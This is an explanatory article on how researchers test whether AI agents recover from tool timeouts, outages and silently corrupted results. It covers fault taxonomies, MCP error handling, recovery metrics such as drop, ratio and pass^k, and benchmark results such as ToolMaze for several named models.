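# Testing whether AI agents recover from tool failures and errors in the middle of a task

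## What can go wrong during a task, and what counts as recovery

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and then choosing the next action. Most actions are tool calls, which are structured requests to outside programs such as a search engine, a booking system or a file editor. These programs can time out, become unavailable, change the format they accept or return wrong values, and a long task has many points at which this can happen. Researchers either break tools on purpose while an agent is working or read the records of runs in which something broke on its own. They check whether the agent noticed the failure, what it did next and whether it still finished the task.

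### The agent loop in one task

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to move a flight from Tuesday to Thursday, for at most $150 extra. The job takes about six tool calls:

1. Look up the booking by its reference number.
2. Search for Thursday flights.
3. Ask for the price of switching to one of them. The airline's system returns a quote with an identifier, valid for twenty minutes.
4. Change the booking, using that identifier.
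5. Charge the difference to the card on file.
6. Email the new itinerary to the traveller.

The model only writes the name of a tool and some arguments, such as a flight search with a route and a date. The harness, which is the software around the model, runs the call on the airline's system, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then writes another call or ends the loop by answering without one. A failed search goes through the same loop. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) describes how the failure reaches the model only as text in the conversation history, and the model has to decide its next step from that text.

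Harness designers also choose when the agent should stop and what happens to errors, according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*. If a harness retries a failed search without telling the model, the model may never see the fault, and a good result is then little evidence that the model can recover.

Models now access many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. An airline that adopts MCP runs a server that lists the airline's tools, each with a name, a description and a schema (a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts). Any application that supports MCP can then offer those tools to a model.

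The July 2026 MCP specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), separates tool execution errors from protocol errors, and the difference matters for recovery. A tool execution error comes back as an ordinary result with an error flag, and it covers outages, bad input and broken business rules. In the specification's example, a call with a past departure date returns a message that the date must be in the future, along with the current date, which is enough for a model to fix the call. Protocol errors cover unknown tools, malformed requests and server errors. Harnesses should pass tool execution errors to the model, but passing on protocol errors is optional. The documentation for the protocol's TypeScript toolkit, Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, describes protocol errors as ones that never reach the model.

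Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal the project has since adopted, describes a case of this problem with a flight-booking tool used from Cursor, a programming application. When a user gave only a day and a month, Cursor typically filled in the year 2024. The tool rejected the date through the protocol channel, and the model sent the same request three times. Anyone scoring that run would record that the agent ignored errors, although no error message had reached it. The proposal moved all such rejections into the channel that models can read.

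### Faults and failures

Engineers of dependable systems settled their terms for what goes wrong long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. One component's failure is a fault for whatever uses that component.

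Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, apply these definitions to tool calls. In the booking task, a bug in the airline's cache (a fault) might leave an old fare in memory (an error), and the pricing tool might then return that fare (the tool's failure). The wrong price is now an external fault for the agent. If the agent goes on to charge the traveller the wrong amount, it has failed as well. Recovery tests cover the stage when the tool has failed but the agent has not yet. They exclude deliberate attacks, such as instructions that someone plants in a tool's output, which are a separate subject.

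### Visibility, duration and origin

A tool can fail explicitly, by returning an error, or silently, by returning a well-formed but wrong result. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested three explicit faults: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. For the silent fault, Kraishan let the call succeed and then changed a number by 20 to 60 percent, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. In the booking task, a silent fault would be a quote of $90 for a change that costs $140, or a list of Thursday flights that omits the cheapest one.

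Software can catch some bad results before the model reads them. MCP lets a tool declare the structure of its output, so a harness that checks results against the declaration will reject a fare that arrives as a word where a number belongs. It will not reject $90, which is a perfectly good number. (The vocabulary is treacherous at this point. In the older engineering literature a "silent failure" is a service that delivers nothing at all. An agent whose tool hangs like that will normally get a timeout message from the harness in the end, which makes the fault explicit, and if the harness has no time limit the run simply stalls.)

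Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault clears after one call, as when the flight search times out but the same search works a second later. An intermittent fault comes and goes, often in bursts, as when the airline's pricing system is overloaded. A permanent fault lasts for the rest of the task, for example because the airline has retired the tool. An agent often can't tell from a single error message how long a fault will last. The simplest way to find out is to try again, and Avižienis and colleagues treated recurrence after a retry as the sign that a fault is not transient.

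Nobody seems to have good figures on how common each duration is. Iannillo and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 57,240 discussion threads from public MCP tool repositories. Of the failures it could classify by duration, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% intermittent and under 1% transient. But people file reports about problems that last long enough to reproduce, so the researchers treat this mix as a stress profile. A year earlier, Iannillo wrote in *ChaosLLM* that most production incidents are transient, but gave no numbers. Both could be true, because the threads only cover failures that someone reported. The threads also give a rough split by visibility: about 71% of the failures were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed content with no error, and the rest were delays and hangs. The 19% is probably too low for real use, because users don't report wrong content they don't notice.

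Failures also differ in where they start. The service caused all the failures described so far except Cursor's wrong year, which was the agent's own mistake. That mistake produced an error message, once the message could get through, but many of an agent's mistakes don't produce one. If the agent picks the return leg instead of the outbound flight in its first call, every later call succeeds and returns accurate results, but the traveller ends up on the wrong plane. Such mistakes are harder to study than service failures because an experimenter can schedule a timeout for an exact call, but must either wait for an agent to make a mistake or plant one in the history.

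| Event in the booking task | Visibility | Duration | Origin | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight search times out once | Explicit | Transient | Service | Retry |
| Pricing tool fails in bursts | Explicit | Intermittent | Service | Retry a few times, then take another route |
| Airline has retired its search tool, but a travel agency's search works | Explicit | Permanent | Service | Take another route |
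| Search refuses a date in the past | Explicit | Until the agent changes the date | Agent | Correct the call |
| Card charge needs a permission the agent lacks | Explicit | Permanent | Service | Stop and tell the user |
| Quote shows $90 instead of $140 | Silent | Transient | Service | Check it against another result, ask again |
| Agent selected the wrong leg of the trip | Silent | Until the agent notices | Agent | Go back and correct the call |

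### Choosing the right response

The responses in the last column of the table fall into four types: retry, correct the call, take another route, or stop and tell the user. Woo and colleagues match the response to the kind of error. The agent should repeat the call after a dropped connection or a rate limit, and resend it with a better value when the error message names a bad one. It can't fix a refused permission, so it should stop and report the problem. They prescribe no single response for a fourth group of errors, such as a missing file, where the agent may need to try another path, use another command or report the problem, depending on the circumstances.

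An agent that keeps retrying after being refused permission uses up its calls, and one that gives up after a timeout abandons a task it could have finished. Models don't always make even the easy choice to retry after a transient error. When Woo and colleagues left such an error in the conversation without any guidance, five of the six open models they tested (7 to 35 billion parameters) repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never repeated it.

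Some faults require the agent to go back a step. If the twenty-minute quote expires before the agent books the change, resending or rewording the booking request won't work, and the agent has to request a new quote. The MCP specification advises tool designers to report in the error message that an identifier has expired, so that the model can create another. Retrying can also be risky. A timeout on the card charge does not prove that the charge failed, so retrying without checking may bill the traveller twice.

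Silent faults are harder because no error alerts the agent, which can only suspect a problem if the task contains conflicting information. For example, if the search in call 2 listed the new flight at $140 above the old fare but the quote in call 3 is $90, an attentive agent can spot the mismatch. If the search results showed no prices, the $90 quote would look ordinary, and a careful human clerk would accept it too. So when an agent misses a silent fault, evaluators have to check whether anything in the run could have revealed it.

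### Noticing, changing plan, reaching the goal

Recovery has several stages, and an agent can fail at any of them. Kraishan takes this idea from research on people who supervise automated machinery, which treats failing to notice a malfunction and failing to respond to it as different problems. For each run, Kraishan recorded whether the agent treated the faulty result as a problem, whether its next action differed from the one that had failed, and whether the task ended in the same state as it did without the injected fault. Kraishan also counted runs in which the agent called the same tool three or more times in a row.

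A low score on the middle measure, changing plan, can be good or bad depending on the failure. After a single timeout, the agent should send the same call again, which Kraishan's definition doesn't count as changing its plan. But when a tool is missing, a low score can mean that the agent stuck with a plan that couldn't work.

The final stage concerns the state of the world, whatever the agent reports. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that agents are hard to evaluate partly because they change things as they work. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked the flight, but Anthropic defines the outcome as whether the reservation exists in the database. Checking the database works well when the task can still be completed. When the only right response is to stop and tell the traveller, the database should show no change, and the test must check the agent's message.

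An agent can also complete a task correctly without ever encountering the fault, which hardly counts as recovery. In the small *ChaosLLM* trial, which gave three OpenAI models simple sums and look-ups, some runs ended correctly even though a tool was set to hang forever. Iannillo read the records and found that in every one of those runs, the model had done the arithmetic itself and never called the broken tool.

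### Where the method comes from

Fault injection, which means breaking a system on purpose to see how it copes, is an old technique. Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990), in *Fault injection for dependability validation*, injected physical faults into prototypes of computers designed to survive them. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) describes methods ranging from probes on a chip's pins and heavy-ion radiation to programs that overwrite memory. It also notes that injection shows how a system handles the faults an experimenter thought of, but not how often real faults occur. Observing a live system captures real faults, but they are rare and occur under widely varying conditions. Researchers studying agents use both approaches and face the same drawbacks.

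Netflix (2011) applied the idea to a running business with Chaos Monkey, a program that switched off the company's production servers at random during working hours while engineers stood by. Netflix compared this to puncturing your own tyre in the driveway on a Sunday afternoon to make sure you can change it on a motorway at night. A sister program, Latency Monkey, added artificial delays. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, later described the practice as a form of experiment. In their example, engineers would make the service that remembers a viewer's place in a film fail for one group of users but not for a control group, then compare how many videos each group started per second.

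Conventional software has no awareness of a fault to measure, as Kraishan observes, so engineers measured only whether it recovered. An agent writes down how it interprets the situation as it works, so researchers can score whether it noticed the fault separately from whether it recovered.

Most ordinary agent benchmarks reveal little about recovery because they test what programmers call the happy path, a run in which nothing goes wrong. A model can score very well on them without ever having to handle a timeout. When a tool malfunctions by accident, the benchmark records only that the run failed, whether the agent overlooked the problem or noticed it and found no way around it. The accident may also affect only some models' runs. Basiri and colleagues cite a study that traced 92% of catastrophic system failures to the mishandling of non-fatal errors, and happy-path tests don't show how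 an agent handles such errors. To compare models on this, an experimenter has to introduce the same fault into each model's run and keep fault-free runs of the same task as the control group.

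## How recovery is scored

A recovery test usually runs each model on the same tasks with injected faults and without them (clean runs). Researchers compute at least seven different scores from these runs, and two scores computed from the same runs can rank two models in opposite orders.

### Success under faults, drop and ratio

The simplest score is success under faults, the share of faulted runs that reach the goal. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses it in ToolMaze, a benchmark that breaks chosen steps of a task. ToolMaze also counts a run as a success if the agent stops properly when nothing can replace the broken tool. This is the first score to check when choosing a model for a service whose tools fail in roughly the same way as in the test, because it estimates how many jobs will get done.

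Success under faults mixes two kinds of failure, though. A model that can't rebook a flight when everything works won't manage it when the search tool times out either. Two other scores take ordinary failures into account:

drop = clean success − success under faults

ratio = success under faults ÷ clean success

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide an agent's success rate under faults by its success rate without faults, and cap the result at 1.

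Here is an invented example. Two models attempt the same tasks, first clean and then with one injected fault in every run.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Practical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success | 90% | 60% | How many jobs get done when the tools work? |
| Success under faults | 63% | 54% | How many get done when a tool fails? |
| Drop | 27 points | 6 points | How many jobs does the fault cost? |
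| Ratio | 0.70 | 0.90 | How much of its normal success does the model keep? |

Model A has the higher success rate under faults, while B has the smaller drop and the better ratio. If a job never has more than one such fault, A is the better choice for a buyer however common faults are, because it succeeds more often both with and without them. The drop matters more to an operator who already runs one of the models and is considering paying for a more dependable search tool. With that tool, up to 27 more jobs in a hundred could succeed with A, but only up to 6 with B. The ratio is mainly for researchers who want to separate fault handling from general competence, and Rabanser and colleagues call their normalisation one of several possible ways to do that.

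Both comparisons with clean runs can mislead when clean success is low. A model with 20% clean success can't drop by more than 20 points, so weak models tend to look robust when scored by drop. The ratio doesn't have this limit, but it becomes unstable when clean success is close to zero. Some papers also use "drop" to mean the fall as a percentage of the clean score. Iannillo and colleagues report a 60% fall, from 8.08 to 3.23 on a ten-point scale of task completion, which is a drop of 4.85 points and a ratio of 0.40.

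Clamping the ratio at 1 adds a small downward bias, because it lowers ratios that land above 1 by chance and leaves those below 1 unchanged. Suppose a fault does no harm and a model's clean success rate is 80%. If chance puts the success rate with the fault at 84% half the time and 76% the other half, the raw ratios are 1.05 and 0.95, which average 1. The clamped ratios average 0.975, so the fault appears slightly harmful.

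These scores usually start from a pass or fail mark for each run, which groups very different outcomes together. An agent that charges the traveller's card and then loses the booking gets the same fail as one that gives up after a single timeout. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) has finer labels: completed, safely aborted, safely refused, safely escalated, unsafely committed, unnecessarily failed and unresolved. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a pass or fail mark also doesn't record when a run became unrecoverable or whether the agent missed a way out.

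### Recovery rate among exposed runs

Because an agent may never meet the injected fault, researchers record exposure, meaning whether the fault actually reached the agent in a given run, and some of them score only the exposed runs:

recovery rate = exposed runs with a valid recovery ÷ all exposed runs

Zhu and colleagues count a recovery as valid if the agent retries after a transient fault, switches to another path, or stops when the task has become impossible. They score recovery separately from final success, so an agent that gets around a failed search tool but later books the wrong leg of a trip has still recovered. A developer can use the recovery rate to decide whether error handling needs work or whether the failures come from somewhere else.

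Counting runs that never met a fault can make a model look more robust than it is. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, 12.2% of the runs under fault injection met no fault, and excluding them increased the measured drop in task completion from 60% to 67%. Similarly, if a fifth of the invented model A's runs under fault injection had met no fault and succeeded at the clean rate of 90%, its success rate among the exposed runs would be only 56%, compared with 63% overall.

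Dropping the unexposed runs creates another problem, because the agent's choices determine which runs are dropped. Two of Kraishan's four faults fired only when the agent called a particular tool, which happened in just 71% and 74% of trials. If one model tends to call that tool and another does the task without it, their exposed runs cover different tasks. Agents also avoid faults by answering without any tools, as in the *ChaosLLM* trial, and this accounts for at least 17 of the 55 unexposed runs in the Iannillo experiment.

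*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) accounts for weak models at an earlier stage, by injecting a fault into a task only if the model has already solved that task without one. This removes the tasks a model can never do, but a single success may be luck. A model that solves a task 60% of the time will fail 40% of its second attempts even without a fault. The filter also means that models can be tested on different sets of tasks.

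Recovery rates also depend on whether they are counted per fault or per run, and the per-fault rate can be high even when many runs fail. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) counts per fault, and one agent design recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it met, or 81%. If a run meets three faults and the agent has an independent 81% chance of recovering from each, it recovers from all three only 53% of the time.

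The score also depends on when researchers assess the agent. In one SSCBench fault, a tool reports that it has updated a reservation when it hasn't. For this fault, He and colleagues found 27 runs in which the agent relied on the false report and only later saw the unchanged reservation. In 26 of them, the agent no longer endorsed the report by the end. Scoring the agent's first reaction would give 27 failures, while scoring its final position would give 26 recoveries. Neither score would establish that the agent had corrected whatever it did in between.

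### Recovery cost

Two agents can both recover while one of them makes many more calls, which matters to an operator who pays for each call or has customers waiting. Zhu and colleagues compare the calls an agent makes, from the first faulty response to the end of the task, with the shortest valid repair:

cost of a successful exposed run = 1 − (calls in the shortest repair ÷ calls made)

cost of a failed exposed run = 1

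In the flight-booking task, suppose the quote has expired when the agent tries to change the booking. The shortest repair takes four calls: get a new quote, change the booking, charge the card and send the email. An agent that needs eight calls has a cost of 0.5. (The formula is one minus a much-used score for navigation, success weighted by path length, which Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, include in their catalogue of agent metrics.)

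The average doesn't distinguish wasted calls from failed runs. An agent that always succeeds but makes twice as many calls as necessary gets 0.5, and so does an agent that repairs half its runs perfectly and fails the rest. Zhu and colleagues also average over all runs and count those with no exposure to a fault as zero, so a model that happens to encounter fewer faults gets a lower average cost. The cost is hard to interpret without the success rate and the exposure rate.

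Kraishan measures effort more simply, as the number of steps in a faulted run minus the average for the same model's clean runs of that task. This avoids having to work out the shortest repair. But an agent that gives up early also takes fewer steps, so a low number can mean either an efficient repair or no repair.

### Agreement with the model's own clean run

Kraishan's recovery score compares the state of the environment at the end of a faulted run with the state the same model reached in a clean run of the same task:

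agreement = fields with the same value in both runs ÷ fields in the clean run

A run with a fault counts as recovered only if its agreement with the fault-free run is 1, meaning that every field matches (for example, a booking, an account balance or a sent message). A weak model doesn't lose marks for tasks it would have failed anyway, but a model that books the same wrong flight in both runs gets full marks. The score is useful for detecting whether a fault changed the result, but much less useful for judging whether the result was correct.

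Comparing the final state of a faulted run with that of a clean run requires a baseline, because the same model can end the same task differently under identical conditions. Suppose an agent reaches one final state in 80% of clean runs and another in the remaining 20%. Two clean runs then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, so a fault with no effect would produce 68% "recovery". Kraishan compared clean runs with each other, found 63.3% agreement, and judged the faulted runs against that figure instead of 100%.

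Scoring by the final state of the database can also miss silent faults. If the pricing tool returns $90 instead of $140 and the agent only passes the price on to the traveller, the database ends up exactly as it would have without the fault. The agent gets full credit for recovering, even though it gave the traveller the wrong price.

### Success in every repeat

An airline that handles thousands of similar requests needs an agent that succeeds every time it gets the same job. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced a score for this called pass^k ("pass hat k"). It is the chance that all k independent runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate for one task is

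pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With 8 successes in 10 runs, pass^3 is 56 ÷ 120, or 47%.

The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. For the same ten runs, pass@3 is 100%, because only two runs failed and any three must include a success. This metric suits a programmer who can test several drafts and keep one that works, but not an airline, which can't rebook a traveller three times and keep the best attempt.

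For a single task with success chance p and independent runs, pass^k is p to the power k. This rule doesn't hold for a benchmark's average success rate, because tasks differ in difficulty, so pass^k can't be predicted from that average alone. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran each of 507 business tasks twenty times without injected faults. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single runs and had a pass^20 of 47.5%. If every task had carried the same 66.5% chance, pass^20 would have been about 0.03%. Kimi-K3 was about nine points behind in single runs, at 57.4%, but about thirty points behind on pass^20, at 17.6%.

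*SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by the single-run success rate to get a relative score, which for k = 20 would be 0.71 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.31 for Kimi-K3. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the model's success rate on a task. This equals 1 when a model always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. A model that fails every task therefore scores 1, so this measure needs to be reported with a success rate. None of these scores can be estimated from one run per task, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes published success rates for too often being based on a single run per task.

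Researchers can also compute pass^k under faults, as Gupta does for several combinations of fault rate and rewording of the instructions. If the faults are random, they may differ between repeats, so a low pass^k may partly reflect bad luck. Injecting the same fault at the same step in every repeat removes that source of variation.

### How faults add up over a task

Longer tasks give faults more chances to strike. Let λ be the chance that any one call meets a fault, and suppose that the calls are independent. A task with n calls then escapes every fault with probability (1 − λ)ⁿ, so

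chance of at least one fault = 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

With λ = 0.1 and ten calls, that is 65%. With twenty calls it is 88%.

Now let r be the chance that the agent survives a fault. A call goes well if no fault occurs, which has probability 1 − λ, or if one occurs and the agent survives it, which has probability λr. These add up to 1 − λ(1 − r). If nothing else can fail, the whole task succeeds when all n calls go well:

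chance of success = (1 − λ(1 − r))ⁿ

At a fault rate of λ = 0.1 per call, an agent would finish 82% of twenty-call tasks if it recovers from 90% of faults (r = 0.9), and 36% if it recovers from half (r = 0.5). The recovery rate needed rises quickly with task length. To finish 90% of tasks at this fault rate, an agent must recover from about 95% of faults when tasks take twenty calls, and about 99% when they take a hundred.

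The λ in these formulas is the rate of faults that reach the model, which can be much lower than the rate an experimenter sets. Rabanser and colleagues inject faults into 20% of calls, but in their published pseudocode the injection software then retries each failed call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only 10.5% of faults persist through all three retries (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so faults would reach the model in about 2% of its calls. Over ten calls, the chance that at least one fault reaches the model would fall from 89% without retries to 19% with them.

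Of the two invented models, A is the better choice for short tasks, but B can be better for long ones. Each of their faulted runs contained exactly one fault, so their ratios, 0.70 for A and 0.90 for B, can serve as rough values of r. Suppose that ordinary failures are independent of faults and that clean success stays at 90% for A and 60% for B at every task length, which is a generous assumption because longer tasks are usually harder. At λ = 0.1, both models finish about 49% of twenty-call tasks. At forty calls, B finishes 40% and A only 27%.

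Under these assumptions, the ratio equals (1 − λ(1 − r))ⁿ, so it depends on the number of calls, n, as well as on the agent's skill. If r is 0.9 and λ is 0.1, the ratio is 0.95 for five-call tasks and 0.82 for twenty-call tasks. A weak model that can only solve the short tasks may therefore get a higher ratio than a stronger one, even if both handle each fault equally well.

Permanent faults break the assumption that calls are independent, because once one call fails, every later call to the same tool fails too. Suppose two hypothetical services each have 10% of all calls fail, and each task needs ten calls to one tool. In the first, transient faults occur at random, so 65% of tasks have at least one, and an agent that recovers from half its faults finishes 60% of the tasks. In the second, the tool fails on every call in 10% of tasks and works perfectly in the rest, so an agent that finds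 another route in half of the affected tasks finishes 95% overall. The formula would have predicted 60% for both services.

The estimate can also be too high. An agent may recover from nearly all transient faults by retrying, but retrying never works when a tool has failed permanently. A tester who uses the value of r from transient faults for permanent ones will therefore greatly overestimate how often the agent recovers.

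When faults are permanent, a tester learns more from counting broken tools than from counting failed calls. The experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, in which all but 9 of the 1,905 injected fault events were permanent, gives weak evidence for this. Runs with one harness met 8.6 fault events on average, against 2.3 with another. Scores fell by 4.3 points on the ten-point scale with both harnesses, and by only about 0.9 points more with the first. If every event had been a separate problem, nearly four times as many should have lowered scores much more. Repeated calls to a broken tool would produce this pattern, because one underlying problem would cause many fault events. The evidence is weak because the harnesses also handle errors differently.

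## Experiments that break one planned step

Some researchers choose a step of each task in advance and break it in every model's run, so that luck doesn't affect the comparison between models. They also know the right response, because they have decided whether a retry will work and whether another tool can do the job. The most detailed experiment of this kind is ToolMaze, which Zhu and colleagues published in June 2026.

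### How ToolMaze breaks a step

ToolMaze has 270 simulated tools for tasks such as booking travel, shopping, managing money and controlling household devices. Each tool imitates a real service but returns answers from a fixed table, so its results don't vary between runs.

Zhu and colleagues used these tools to build 400 tasks as dependency graphs, which show the earlier results each call needs. For each task, a language model assembled the graph, and software listed every valid route through it. A language model then wrote the user's request. Another model tried to reconstruct the graph from the request alone, and the researchers discarded the task if it couldn't. Because they listed the routes in advance, they know whether the task can still be finished after a fault and how many calls the shortest repair takes.

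There are 100 tasks at each of four levels of complexity:

- **Linear:** five to seven calls in a fixed chain, with no substitute for any tool.
- **One substitute:** another tool, or a short series of tools, can replace one of the steps.
- **Two routes:** two separate series of tools lead to the same result, so an agent that abandons one has to complete the other.
- **Several branches:** at least two such choices in one task, which takes 11 calls on average.

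Each task has a clean version and four faulty ones, which makes 2,000 test cases.

One of the linear tasks uses a tool that converts dates and times. In the explicit transient version, the agent's first call to the converter returns a prepared error, and a second call works. The agent passes if it retries and finishes the chain. One agent gave up on the converter after one call and left the rest of the task undone. In the explicit permanent version, the converter fails on every call and nothing can replace it, so the agent has to stop and report the problem. In the silent transient version, the first call returns corrupted data in the right format and the second returns correct data. In the silent permanent version, the data are corrupt every time and the agent again has to stop. One agent failed because it went on to the next tool even though it had recognised the corruption.

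When several tools can do the same step, the test needs an extra rule, because the agent might happen to pick one that works. The injection software breaks whichever of the interchangeable tools the agent calls first and leaves the others working. In one household task, the tool that sets a light fails permanently, and the agent can pass by taking the alternative route and completing the remaining steps. When a task has several branches, each branch can have its own fault. The testbed in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) similarly breaks the first call to a chosen tool, but its tools make real operating-system calls.

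Every model gets the same prepared response to a given fault, but what it sees afterwards can differ. He and colleagues point out that one agent's later calls may turn up information that contradicts a false result, while another's may not. Some agents also never encounter the fault. On tasks with one substitute, Qwen3.5 397B recovered from 68.33% of the explicit transient faults it encountered, or 41 of 60 runs. In another 40 runs, it never called a tool that could have failed.

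### Results for nine models

Zhu and colleagues tested three proprietary models and six open-weight ones (models that anyone can download). Their standard prompt doesn't mention failures, and a second prompt warns about them. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed. The averages cover all four fault types.

| Model | Clean | Explicit transient | Average with faults | Average with faults and warning |
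|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.00 | 49.00 | 21.94 | 42.00 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.75 | 60.00 | 27.25 | 33.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25 | 59.75 | 26.38 | 46.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.00 | 67.25 | 31.19 | 43.56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.75 | 68.00 | 31.12 | 40.81 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 56.50 | 36.50 | 19.00 | 21.94 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 42.25 | 42.50 | 16.88 | 23.94 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 42.00 | 42.25 | 16.63 | 22.06 |
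| Qwen3.5 35B | 41.50 | 40.50 | 16.94 | 19.31 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the best clean score, 77.00% compared with 69.75% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. With explicit transient faults, which a retry would fix, Claude drops to 49.00% and DeepSeek only to 68.00%. Claude loses the most on linear tasks, falling from 87% to 36%. A user would much prefer that Claude stop and report the error than carry on without the missing result, but the scores don't distinguish between the two.

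Small differences between these scores could be due to chance. A score near 70% on 400 tasks has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and Zhu and colleagues also list a second clean score for each model, which differs from the one in the table by 0.75 to 3.5 points. DeepSeek's second clean score is 68.00%, the same as its score with explicit transient faults, so there's no good evidence that those faults lowered its score. Claude's 28-point drop is far too large to be due to chance.

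Explicit transient faults barely reduce the three Qwen models' task success either, partly because these models fail more than half of the tasks anyway and some of their runs never reach the fault. They also retry fairly well. In runs that reached the fault, they recovered 75–78% of the time, compared with about 60% for Claude.

Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on tasks that those two models had written, which is one reason to treat the proprietary models' results with caution. Models may find it easier to follow requests phrased in their own style, but the results don't show how large that advantage would be.

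### Prompts that mention failure

The warning prompt tells the agent that tools may fail or return unexpected data, and that other combinations of tools may do the same job. It also tells the agent to check whether results are complete and plausible, and to stop and report if a step can't be done. This table gives success rates without and with the warning:

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
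|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit transient | 49.00 → 75.50 | 68.00 → 71.25 | 59.75 → 65.25 |
| Explicit permanent | 27.00 → 39.50 | 34.75 → 46.75 | 30.00 → 42.50 |
| Silent transient | 5.75 → 27.75 | 12.00 → 25.50 | 6.75 → 43.25 |
| Silent permanent | 6.00 → 25.25 | 9.75 → 19.75 | 9.00 → 34.00 |

With the warning, Claude almost regains its clean score under explicit transient faults. Its recovery rate for these faults rises to 90.6%, about the same as DeepSeek's 90.4%. So Claude was already able to retry, and the large gap between the two models under the standard prompt reflects their default behavior. The warning also changes the ranking by average across all four fault types, with Gemini rising from fourth to first, Claude rising from fifth to third, and DeepSeek dropping from second to fourth.

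Some of the improvement comes from giving the agent permission to stop. The standard prompt requires the agent to complete every part of the request and doesn't describe any acceptable way to give up, but stopping is the only way to pass a linear task with a permanent fault. Under the standard prompt, no model passed more than 9% of the linear tasks with explicit permanent faults. With the warning, Gemini passed 60%, DeepSeek 39% and Claude 21%. The low scores without the warning at least partly measure how firmly models obey an instruction to finish.

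Advice about failures can also make agents less likely to succeed. *AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026; not the Gupta of ReliabilityBench) tested this with planned faults in a working installation of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. Agents had to read some files, open an issue, write a report and verify the result. When an agent tried to finish with required steps missing, it received either recovery advice or a neutral message inviting it to take one more turn. Compared with the neutral message, the advice lowered the success rate of GPT-4o mini by 8.33 percentage points and that of the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol by 7.91. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the difference was too small to show whether the advice helped or hurt.

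In 20 matched pairs of runs, GPT-4o mini succeeded with the neutral message but failed with the advice. All 20 involved rate limits, which clear if the agent waits. Each time, the agent given the advice stopped calling tools and reported that the task was incomplete. This may be because the advice ended with an instruction to report incomplete if any step remained blocked, but Gupta could not separate the effect of that instruction from that of the rest of the message.

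ToolMaze's warning also tells agents when to stop, but it comes before the task begins, so these results don't directly contradict each other. They do show that if one warning helps, another may not. Gupta later revised the advice, and it then helped GPT-4o mini. It couldn't improve the results of GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude, which completed every recoverable case observed without it. Warnings may well matter less for newer models, although the GitLab task is easy because the prompt supplies the exact text the agent has to write.

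### Silent faults and alternative routes

Silent faults cause much larger losses than explicit ones in ToolMaze. Under the standard prompt, Claude completed only 5.75% of tasks with a silent transient fault, even though a second call would have returned the right data. The warning helps, but even with it the nine models recovered on average from only about 28% of silent transient faults, compared with 81.44% of explicit ones. For permanent faults, the averages were about 18% for silent and 38.12% for explicit. This gap is narrower mainly because agents already do badly on explicit permanent faults.

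Zhu and colleagues told the language model that generated these errors to make each one detectable by common sense, without outside information. Its instructions gave examples such as a negative price, a city at −50°C, a count of ten items above a list of two, and a confirmed booking with no booking number. The model won't have followed the rule perfectly, but most of these errors should be far easier to spot than a $90 quote for a $140 flight change. Zhu and colleagues blame excessive trust in tool outputs. Kraishan found a similar weakness in agents, which treated 58.8% of silent faults as a problem, compared with 91.3% of explicit ones. But trust can't be the whole explanation, because the agent in the date-conversion task saw that the data were corrupt and used the next tool anyway.

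What an agent can do about a permanent fault depends on the structure of the task. DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rates illustrate this:

| Task structure | Valid routes per task | Clean | Explicit permanent | Explicit permanent with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 82 | 5 | 39 |
| One substitute | 2 | 74 | 68 | 75 |
| Two routes | 2 | 74 | 38 | 41 |
| Several branches | 6 on average | 49 | 28 | 32 |

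DeepSeek handles a permanent fault well when it can replace the broken tool directly. When it has to leave one series of tools and complete another, its success rate falls by about half. The warning that tools can fail hardly helps here, so DeepSeek probably has trouble planning the new route.

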